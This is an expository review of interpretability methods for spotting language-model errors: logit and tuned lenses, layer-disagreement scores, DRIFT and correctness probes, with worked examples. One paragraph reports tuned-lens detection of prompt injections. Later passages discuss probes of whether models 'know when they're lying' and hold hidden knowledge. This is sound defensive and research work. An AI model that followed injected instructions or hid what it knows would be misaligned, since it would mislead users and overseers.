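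### The tuned lens and trained exits

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents several models in which that assumption fails. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top token at more than half of the layers was often the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. At most layers, the average of its predictions over many texts was 4 to 5 bits away from the final layer's average. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

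They gave two reasons for these failures, and the tuned lens corrects for each. The first is that later layers may add roughly the same vector whatever the input. Setting their sum to zero then removes something that the output step relies on. The tuned lens adds a learned constant vector b(ℓ) in its place. The second reason is that the layers encode information differently, and the differences grow with the distance between layers. The tuned lens therefore also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A(ℓ), which translates it into the format of the last layer:

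tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens applied to A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

Both the missing constant and the difference in format vary with depth, so each layer needs its own A and b. Training changes only A and b, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the lens's output and the model's final distribution on ordinary text. Fitting A and b for all the layers took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The predictions were much less biased than those of the logit lens and gave higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

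The training target affects what a disagreement means. Kaya's side classifiers learned from correct labels, so they could learn to be right where the network is wrong. The tuned lens learns to match the final layer, even when that layer is wrong. If it still decodes a different answer, the later layers probably changed the prediction in a way that a fixed translation of the hidden state could not capture. This makes the disagreement more informative about late overrides, but it is not in itself evidence that the earlier answer is better.

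Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the sequence of predictions across layers could reveal a prompt injection, which is text meant to replace the user's instructions with an attacker's. They ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks and fitted detectors only to normal prompts. On five of the tasks, the better of two tuned-lens detectors had an AUROC of 1.00. However, a simpler detector, which measured how unusual a single middle-layer hidden state was, also scored 1.00 on those five, so detecting the attacks seldom required reading every layer.

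Other researchers built early exits into language models to make them faster. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) describes a system that decides for each token whether to stop early and ran about three times as fast as the full model. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Accelerated Generation Techniques in Large Language Models* (2024), one of the system's three confidence measures was a small linear classifier that used the hidden state to predict whether to exit. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024) describes prediction heads with their own trained weights, attached to a shared model. Each head answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set on held-out data to reach a chosen accuracy. These methods are meant to stop early without harming the output, so the program should keep computing when the layers disagree on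 a token, and it doesn't need to check whether the last layer is wrong.

### Readouts that favour one answer

A readout can be biased towards one answer whatever the question. In an extreme case, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B on true-or-false logic puzzles and found that the second-to-last layer gave "True" a probability of over 90% regardless of the puzzle.

A biased layer that always decodes to "True" can appear to hold correct answers that the model fails to give. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half with the answer "True" and half with "False", and gets 100 of each kind wrong. The layer is right on the 100 questions where the model wrongly answered "False", so an analyst could report that an inner layer held the correct answer for half of the model's errors, although the layer had no information about any question. The layer would be useless as an error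 detector because it disagrees with every "False" answer, and so flags half of the errors (100 of 200) and half of the correct answers (400 of 800).

Random noise can mislead in the same way. On a question with two options, any layer that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. If six layers each gave independent random answers, at least one would be right on 98% of these questions. With 200 labels, as in Kaya's photographs, a random answer is far less likely to be right. Counts of answers that were correct in an early layer but wrong in a later one are therefore much weaker evidence on true-or-false questions than on questions with many possible answers.

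Xie and colleagues corrected the bias separately at each layer:

1. Collect the layer's probabilities for "True" and "False" on every question in the dataset.
2. Divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two, so that other tokens no longer matter.
3. Find the median of these values over all questions.
4. Count the layer's prediction as "True" if its value is at or above the median, and as "False" otherwise.

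Suppose a layer gives "True" values of 0.92, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 on four questions, and the correct answers are False, False, True and True. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the layer's bias towards "True" makes it predict "True" every time, so it gets two right. With the median, 0.955, as the cut-off, it gets all four right, because it gave higher values to the questions whose answer is True.

The correction needs no labels for individual questions, but it assumes that half of the answers are "True". Xie and colleagues ensured this by balancing their datasets. If 80 of 100 answers were "True", using the median as the cut-off would still label about half of them "False", and at least 30 predictions would be wrong. The method also needs a batch of questions, because one question has no useful median. Checking answers one at a time would mean taking the cut-off from earlier questions and hoping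 that new ones resemble them. The method also works only for a short list of possible answers, which rules out most free-text questions. A tuned lens removes much of the average bias without these requirements, but it is trained on general text, so it could still favour "True" in a particular kind of prompt.

### Misleading examples and what later work found

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, extended to language models the idea that an image network can make a correct early prediction and a wrong final one. They tested 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets for classifying texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify. The labels were all correct in one condition and consistently wrong for every class in another, so that all positive reviews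 might be labelled "negative". The researchers decoded each layer with the logit lens and applied a median correction, which Xie and colleagues later adopted. Because they corrected the last layer too, the bias described above can't by itself explain why an earlier layer did better.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. After a certain depth, it rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, this split began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 datasets for the full models and for versions whose late layers add nothing.

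| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Removing GPT-J's late layers recovered 10 of the 28 points it had lost because of the wrong examples. The gains for the other two models were much smaller, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-NeoX's gain could easily be due to chance. The effect was more consistent in Llama-2-7B, where answers read from layer 19 were more accurate than the full model's on all 14 datasets.

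Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Certain late heads picked out earlier examples of the same class as the new text and raised the probability of their labels. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J closed 39% of the gap between correct and wrong examples on average, while switching off five random heads barely helped. Switching off heads gives stronger evidence than the readings alone because it changes the model's behaviour.

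The final answer is arguably not an error. If every example in the prompt calls a positive review "negative", a model that does the same is following the pattern it was shown. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the two labels with "A" and "B" on one dataset, answers read from the early layers were no better than chance. So the early layers were using the ordinary meaning of the labels rather than a mapping learned from the prompt. This doesn't establish which answer a user would want.

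Later studies have reproduced the pattern in some models and failed to find it in others. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find it in three models that the logit lens could not decode. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two further groups of attention heads that help process false examples. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), the logit lens decoded the correct label almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, with or without misleading labels. By layer 14, the rate had fallen to 0% with misleading labels and 49% in the control condition. Copying activations between paired runs confirmed that the upper layers cause much of the difference. The results at layers 9 to 11 are less certain, because a readout biased towards the correct label would produce them in both conditions.

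The pattern also appears without false examples in the prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models asked to count characters had the right count in their middle layers but suppressed it near the end. In LLaMA3.2-3B, a single feed-forward step in the last layer caused nearly all of the suppression. But *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found no such reversal in Llama-3.1-70B. It used prompts in which a user states a right or wrong opinion, and measured how strongly that opinion affected the model's answer at each layer. The effect was largest at the final layer, so reading the answer from an earlier layer would not have helped.

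Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result on school arithmetic problems with Llama-3.2-1B. They scored each layer by how closely its hidden state lined up with the output weights of the token that layer ranked highest. Correct solutions tended to score higher than wrong ones a few layers before the end, but the separation was clearest at the last layer.

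## Whether disagreement between layers signals an error

When earlier layers disagree with the last one, the final answer may be wrong, or the later layers may have corrected a poor first guess. Researchers have built several scores from such disagreements, with mixed results. In some experiments the layers agreed more on correct answers, while in others correct reasoning contained more tokens whose predictions settled only in the later layers.

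### Three measures of disagreement

Xie and colleagues count layers. Their internal consistency score is the share of intermediate layers whose latent prediction matches the final answer:

internal consistency = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ 1(answer at layer ℓ = final answer)

The sum runs over layers 1 to L − 1. It is computed at the token that states the answer, after each layer's bias towards "True" or "False" is corrected. All layers have equal weight, including the earliest ones, whose predictions are mostly noise.

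Chen and colleagues instead measure how late a token's distribution gets close to its final form. For each layer they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions:

D(ℓ) = H((p_L + p_ℓ)/2) − ½ · H(p_L) − ½ · H(p_ℓ)

Here H is entropy, p_ℓ is the distribution decoded at layer ℓ, and p_L is the final layer's distribution. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which D is at most 0.5. A token is "deep-thinking" if its settling depth is in roughly the last 15% of the network, and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

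Suppose a ten-layer model answers a true-or-false question and has a vocabulary of only two tokens, "True" and "False".

| Layer | Probability of "False" | Latent prediction | Distance from the final distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | True | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.05 | True | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.10 | True | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.60 | False | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.10 | True | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.05 | True | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.10 | True | 0.62 |
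| 8 | 0.30 | True | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.80 | False | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.95 | False | 0 |

The final answer is "False". Two of the nine intermediate layers match it, so the internal consistency is 2/9, or 0.22. For the distance at layer 4, the average of 0.60 and 0.95 is 0.775, which gives an entropy of 0.769. The entropies for 0.60 and 0.95 are 0.971 and 0.286, which average 0.629, so the distance is 0.769 − 0.629 = 0.14. This is the first distance below 0.5, so the settling depth is 4.

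The prediction then moves away again for three layers, which this definition ignores. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the distance must stay below the threshold from the settling layer to the end. Under it, the token settles at layer 8. If layers 8 to 10 count as deep, as in a ten-layer illustration by Chen and colleagues, the stricter definition classifies the token as deep, while the first classifies it as shallow.

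Layer 8 also shows that the two kinds of score can conflict. It still decodes to "True", but its distribution is already close enough to the final one to count as settled. A threshold of 0.5 is loose when there are only two plausible answers, so a token can settle before the layers have switched to the model's final answer.

The third measure doesn't decode anything. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, average the hidden states of all tokens in a stretch of text, which gives one vector H(ℓ) per layer. They then compare layers by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the distance is 0.04. One version of their instability score averages the distances between neighbouring middle layers, and the other averages the distance from each middle layer to the last layer:

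neighbour instability = (1/N) · Σ (1 − cos(H(ℓ), H(ℓ+1)))

final-layer instability = (1/N) · Σ (1 − cos(H(ℓ), H(L)))

N is the number of middle layers, defined as the middle third of the network (layers 10 to 21 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B). Because the measure needs no list of possible answers, it works on free text and avoids the bias of the logit lens. However, a hidden state can change direction a lot without changing the answer, and even a small change can switch the answer.

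### Evidence that disagreement marks errors

Xie and colleagues began with linear probes on Llama-2-7B. They gave the model logic puzzles about invented categories from the PrOntoQA dataset and trained the probes to predict whether the statement in question was true. The probes became more accurate as the model wrote out its reasoning. But near the end of the reasoning, probes on middle layers were more accurate than probes on later ones, so some information about the right answer seemed harder to read in the later layers.

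They then computed internal consistency for Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral 8×7B. The four datasets contained true-or-false questions on reading comprehension, tracking coin flips and two kinds of logic puzzle. Averaged over models and datasets, correct answers had higher internal consistency than wrong ones, and accuracy rose with consistency.

In one puzzle, the model has to decide whether Polly, a "jompus", is amenable. One solution sampled from Mistral-7B followed the stated rules from jompus to tumpus to yumpus and correctly answered "False", with an internal consistency of 0.875. Another used a made-up rule that jompuses are "impuses" and answered "True", with a score of 0.656. These were the highest and lowest scores for that puzzle, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Xie and colleagues show the overall gap as a pair of distributions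 and do not give an AUROC, which makes it hard to compare internal consistency with other detectors.

The models were also weak on some of the tasks. Llama-2-7B got 51.7% of the PrOntoQA puzzles right when reasoning step by step with greedy decoding, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and we should not expect any score to separate those from unlucky ones.

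It is also uncertain whether internal consistency adds any information beyond the final probabilities. When the researchers used each signal to weight votes among sampled answers, internal consistency without tuned layer weights gave higher average accuracy than the final layer's confidence in five of eight comparisons and lower in three.

Asking the models to reason before answering raised their accuracy but lowered their internal consistency, so a user who chose between the two kinds of prompt by consistency score would pick the less accurate one. The score is only useful for comparing answers that the model produced in the same way.

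The evidence that instability in the hidden states signals an error is less direct. Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested a score that combines instability with the probability of the text. The score differed between true and false answers on TruthfulQA, and between summaries with and without false statements, with p-values below 10⁻¹³. Because the score combines two measures, these results don't show how much instability contributes. They also built a decoder that penalises unstable text. It raised the share of truthful answers from Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA from 66% to 80%, but the share was 76% with the penalty set to zero. Most of the gain therefore came from another part of the decoder, which compares candidate stretches of text instead of single tokens.

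Another kind of disagreement is a reversal, in which one layer undoes the change that the previous layer made. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) decode every layer into a distribution, subtract each distribution from the next, and take the cosine between successive changes. A value near −1 means that a layer moves the prediction in the opposite direction from the previous layer. When they removed layers of Llama-3-8B one at a time, removing a layer with a negative value tended to raise accuracy, except for the last layer, which the output step needs.

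Their method blends the hidden state after a reversing layer with the one before it. On Llama-3-8B, this raised all nine of their accuracy measures by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The formula is supposed to discount a layer more when its reversal is stronger, but at the best setting the weight on the layer's own output always lies between 0.497 and 0.5. The experiment therefore tests whether reversing layers do harm, but provides little evidence about whether stronger reversals do more. Nobody in the study used reversals to predict whether a particular answer was wrong, so the evidence is about layers rather than individual errors.

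### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the hidden states of one intermediate layer to predict whether the model's answer is correct. It does not compare layers, although its title refers to "representational inconsistencies". One version uses only the question, so it can run before the model writes anything, and a second version also uses the answer. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

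The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows the better of semantic entropy and HaloScope, an earlier detector that also uses hidden states.

| Dataset | DRIFT, question only | DRIFT, question and answer | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
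| WebQuestions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

DRIFT had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. The exceptions were Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-4B on MMLU-Pro, where the models answered only 15% and 27% of the questions correctly, leaving few correct answers for training the detector. With the layer fixed in advance, most scores on datasets the detector had not been trained on were between 0.72 and 0.88 for the question-only version and between 0.75 and 0.93 when the answer was included.

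These results are good, but they are not evidence that disagreement signals an error. The question-only version predicts which questions the model will get wrong. It gives every answer to a question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot signal disagreement with a particular answer.

On WebQuestions, the detector for Qwen2.5-7B did best at about layer 20 of 28, and its AUROC then declined gradually. For Llama-2-7B, the best layer was about 14 of 32. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because choosing the next token doesn't require it. That would explain why an intermediate layer can help to detect errors even when it decodes to the same answer as the last layer.

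They also say that DRIFT detects uncertainty and cannot find systematic errors that a model learned from wrong training data, or logical errors in its reasoning. They infer this from their understanding of the method and did not test it on those errors. They may be too pessimistic, since Tan and colleagues' probes stayed well above chance on self-consistent errors, some of which probably came from false beliefs in the training data.

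### Evidence that late settling marks correct reasoning

Chen and colleagues interpret changes in a token's prediction at late layers as useful work. In their view, the later a prediction settles, the more of the network it needed. In a response from GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late.

They tested this on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort each, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and three sets of competition mathematics problems. For each combination of model and question set, they drew 25 responses per question, sorted the responses by deep-thinking ratio into five equal groups, and computed each group's accuracy. They then correlated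 the ratio with accuracy across the five groups.

The average correlation was 0.687 over 32 combinations, compared with 0.605 for the best score based on the final layer's probabilities. Thirty of the correlations were positive. The two negative ones, −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, were both on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

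Grouping the responses makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for single responses. Suppose accuracy in the five groups is 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%. The points can then lie on a straight line, giving a correlation of 1. But if the ratio carries no further information within each group, its AUROC for separating right from wrong responses is only about 0.52. A correlation over five points is also unstable. It has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. The large majority of the 32 correlations are positive, which is better evidence that some relationship exists, although they are not independent because they share models and questions.

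Response length could explain part of the link between the deep-thinking ratio and accuracy. Shorter responses were more often correct, and the negative of the token count had an average correlation of 0.594 with accuracy. In one example from the 2025 AIME, a wrong response of 27,724 tokens had a deep-thinking ratio of 13.9%, while a correct one of 3,725 tokens had a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response contained long stretches of hesitation and ended in a guess. Since ordinary connecting words settle early, a rambling response may have a low ratio because it contains more of them, even if the tokens in its calculations settle as late as those in a shorter response. Comparing right and wrong responses of similar length would help separate these explanations.

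The result also depends on how one measures distance. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the Jensen–Shannon version had correlations of 0.869 on the 2025 AIME and 0.895 on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The correlations were −0.698 and 0.409 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and 0.633 and 0.172 with the cosine distance between hidden states. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to numerical instability in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is plausible.

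### Possible explanations for the conflict

The findings may be compatible because they concern different tokens. Xie and colleagues scored the one token that states the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged over every token in responses that could be thousands of tokens long. In the GPT-OSS-120B example, the answer "13" settled in a late layer when it first appeared and in gradually earlier layers as the model repeated it. By the time a model states its final answer, it is often copying a result from its own reasoning. If the layers still disagree there, its reasoning may not have reached a clear answer. Late settling in the middle of a calculation may simply show where the model is working out the result. This explanation is untested because neither study computed both scores on the same responses.

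The type of task does not fully explain the difference in sign. True-or-false puzzles differ from competition mathematics in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. But a short list of possible answers is not enough to reverse the sign, because on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, the deep-thinking ratio correlated positively with accuracy for all eight model variants, at 0.718 or above. Conversely, Li and colleagues linked reversals between layers to errors on school arithmetic as well as on multiple-choice questions, although blending the layers raised arithmetic accuracy by only half a point.

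The models also differ in age. Llama-2 and the first Mistral models date from 2023 and had no training in reasoning at length. The later study used reasoning models, and neither group tested both kinds. Yauw and colleagues studied settling depth in three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, but they asked a different question. They used a statistical measure to identify the tokens whose hidden states depended most strongly on the correct answer, then checked whether these tokens settled late. Between 63% and 94% did, depending on the model and subject.

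That overlap is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tokens settle late. If 80% do, then about 80% of any random selection will too. Yauw and colleagues criticise the deep-thinking measure for flagging too many tokens to be informative on its own, but their stricter definition can only move a token's settling depth later, so it adds to the number flagged.

With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate at higher levels of reasoning effort, but its deep-thinking ratio was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher effort the model spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less depth for each. Deeper settling was therefore associated with higher accuracy within a given level of effort but with lower accuracy between levels. Internal consistency behaved similarly when Xie and colleagues changed the prompt, so neither score has a fixed meaning across settings,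 even for one model.

A late change in the prediction can also either correct an answer or corrupt it, depending on the input. The most direct evidence for this comes from the experiments by Halawi and colleagues with correct and wrong examples. One could try to tell the two apart by the path the prediction takes through the layers. For some tokens, the early layers decode to unrelated words before later layers converge on an answer. For others, the layers first decode to a rival answer before switching to the final one. Both kinds of token may settle equally late, but only the second shows a conflict between answers. The reversal measure comes closest to making this distinction, but it would still need to be tested on individual answers.

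### Wrong answers that form early

All these explanations concern answers that change between layers. If a wrong answer appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones, internal consistency is close to 1 and the settling depth is low, just as when the model recalls a fact easily and correctly. A rule that treats early settling as suspicious would flag both the wrong answer and the easy correct one.

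Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, found errors of this kind in Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts sound as well as text. They asked it the same multiple-choice question about each clip twice, once with the audio and once with a caption the model had written. They then selected 73 clips for which the model answered correctly from the audio but wrongly from the caption. For a recording of a roar, for example, it answered "lion" from the audio and "wolf" from the caption.

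For each of these clips, the researchers used the logit lens to find the depth at which the wrong concept first overtook the right one in the run with the caption. The median depth was 12% of the way through the network, or about layer 6 of 48. The wrong concept took the lead within the first fifth of the layers in 59% of cases, and before the output layer in 85%. In separate tests with audio, the sound began to significantly affect how well the lens could read the correct answer at about the same depth, 12%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model typically settled on the wrong concept early and never revised it.

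The sample was not representative of errors in general, because the researchers chose clips whose captions had lost a decisive detail, so the model often could not recover the right answer from the text. Errors might develop differently when the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. The timing is also uncertain, because the median falls in the early layers, where the researchers acknowledge that the logit lens is unreliable. A concept can also lead briefly at one point before it leads consistently in later layers.

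Even so, the result casts doubt on whether depth alone can separate right answers from wrong ones. The share of errors a layer-based score can detect depends on how many form early and how many come from late changes. The suppressed character counts described earlier are examples of late changes. In Kaya and colleagues' main image network, by contrast, most errors had no correct early prediction. There are no comparable figures for current language models answering ordinary factual questions.

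The errors that repeated sampling misses may be especially hard for these scores to detect. Sampling adds randomness only after the last layer, so samples of a short answer will nearly always agree if its final probability is very high. If a wrong answer of this kind is the most probable from an early layer onwards, the layers will agree too. But it could also become the most probable only in the last layers, and then the layers would disagree even though the samples agree. Measuring internal consistency on self-consistent errors and on equally unanimous correct answers would show which case is more common, but none of the studies of layer disagreement did this.

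## Probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct

A score based on disagreement between layers does not distinguish late changes that correct an answer from those that corrupt it. A probe trained on answers that researchers have marked as right or wrong can learn such distinctions. Its measured performance depends on the labels, the hidden states used as input and the methods it is compared with.

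### Building a probe

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used a fairly standard procedure to train probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from FinQA, a dataset that financial analysts wrote about company filings. For each question, the model must calculate a number, such as a percentage change, from a text and a table.

1. Collect the model's own answers. Each model answered about 6,100 questions once with greedy decoding, writing out its reasoning first.
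2. Label them. A program compared each number with the reference answer and accepted differences of up to 2%. It also accepted certain changes of scale, because many reference answers were decimal fractions while the models answered in per cent. Between 58% and 61% of the answers marked correct matched only after rescaling, so a stricter program would have taught the probe that most right answers were wrong. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are still wrong.
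3. Choose a layer and tokens. Wang fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds of the network's depth and averaged the hidden states h(t) of all T tokens that the model had written.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to these averages.
5. Test it on questions that it did not see in training.

The classifier is the linear probe introduced earlier, applied to an average instead of a single hidden state:

score = σ(w · h̄ + b), where h̄ = (1/T) · Σ h(t) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

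Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

loss = −Σ [y · ln(score) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − score)] + λ · |w|²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum penalises scores that are far from the label, and the last term keeps the weights small. Keeping them small matters because a hidden state of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, and with fewer examples than that, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

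For the same reason, a probe's score is meaningful only on questions it has not seen, and these must be properly separate from the training questions. Wang split the questions into five parts, keeping all questions about one document in the same part, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. On TAT-QA, a second financial set with 1,138 questions about 278 documents, splitting the questions at random instead inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

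A probe can score an AUROC above 0.5 on unseen questions without using anything the model learned. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it reached 0.625. A random network still turns different texts into different vectors, so the probe could use surface features of the text. On these questions, 0.625 is therefore a fairer baseline than 0.5.

The exact layer mattered less. AUROC rose from 0.67–0.70 at the input to 0.76–0.79 at about two-thirds of the depth, then stayed roughly level. Llama's best layer was halfway up, but using the fixed layer lowered its AUROC by only 0.013.

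### Which token the probe reads

Like the question-only version of DRIFT, a probe on the last token of the question cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question.

Some tokens in an answer are more useful to a probe than others. Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, whatever follows. In their example, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. In most earlier work, researchers probed the last token of the response or of the prompt.

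The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on three datasets: TriviaQA, Winobias (sentences that test whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to) and a set of mathematics problems. The last row shows an output-level score, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens.

| Signal | Mistral-7B: trivia | Mistral-7B: Winobias | Mistral-7B: maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Llama-3-8B: Winobias | Llama-3-8B: maths |
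|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18. Within a response, the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and recovered somewhat at the end. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The dip may occur because a hidden state in the middle of a phrase such as "an iconic city" mainly serves to predict the next word.

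Choosing better tokens can also improve output-level scores. For Mistral on mathematics, the lowest logit had an AUROC of 0.51 over the whole response and 0.71 over the exact answer. Using the better tokens only for the probe will therefore exaggerate the probe's advantage over these scores.

Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find the exact answer in a response. Wang avoided this extra step by averaging activations over the whole response, which in all three models worked better than reading the last token of the prompt.

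### Error types and answers the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether the kind of error a model tends to make can be predicted from its hidden states. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For each pattern, they trained a probe to distinguish it from the others using only the hidden state of the greedy answer.

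| Pattern in thirty samples | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Probes can thus predict fairly well from a single response whether further samples would give different answers. They were worst at recognising questions on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, which consistency checks also handle worst. This would make sense if the hidden states behind a repeated error resembled those behind a repeated correct answer.

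However, each probe had to separate one pattern from all the rest, so a probe for repeated errors had to distinguish them from scattered errors as well as from correct answers. Only the second distinction matters for error detection. The category of repeated errors is also broad, because it includes any case where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least fifteen of thirty samples. Tan and colleagues counted only errors repeated in every sample, and their correctness probes still scored well above chance on them.

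The Welsh town example is one of the cases in this category where the correct answer appears at least once. To test how often a probe selects such a rare answer, Orgad and colleagues used a correctness probe to choose one of the thirty samples. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 points in groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, but it rose little where the model was already mostly right.

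The way the questions were sorted partly explains this contrast. Departing from the majority answer can only help when one wrong answer fills more than half of the samples, since a majority vote is then certain to be wrong, and it can only hurt when most samples are right. Accuracy also rose over all questions combined on all three datasets, which is more convincing because the sorting cannot explain it.

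### Knowledge that models hold but do not express

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, helped start this line of work. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to classify statements as true or false from the hidden states of models reading them. They made most of the statements from templates, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", with a random wrong value in the false version. They tested the probe on a topic left out of its training. Using the best layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe averaged 83% accuracy over six topics.

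Across several models and datasets, probes and direct questions disagree mostly when at least one of them is uncertain. If a model gives "false" a probability of 52% and a probe gives "true" 55%, the two disagree, but neither number is much evidence about whether the statement is true. This uncertainty explains many cases of disagreement, which has been interpreted as something like deception.

Gekhman and colleagues made the claim of hidden knowledge precise. For one question and one way of scoring answers, they define

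K = correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

K is the within-question AUROC, except that ties count as zero. A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its hidden states has a higher average K than every score that uses only its output probabilities. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise its K by detecting which questions are hard.

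"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" describes a probe trained on pairs of answers to the same question. Each pair combined a correct answer that the model gave under greedy decoding with a wrong answer sampled from the model. The probe was tested on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The paper measures performance with K, the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. The probe had a higher K than the best score based on the model's output in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of question. The average relative increase was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

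For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand, as with "Volvo Buses". In 7.2% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model gave it a probability below 1%. That is about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. The probe probably did better than chance, because a random score would match that rate only if each of these questions had about seven distinct wrong candidates, and 1,000 samples on a question the model can't answer are likely to contain many more.

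The comparison with output scores is less conclusive. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the study tested only three. The best of these, self-assessment, correctly ordered five of the eight pairs in the Volvo example. None of the three scores was trained, whereas the probe was trained on labelled answers, so some of the gap may come from the training rather than from the hidden states.

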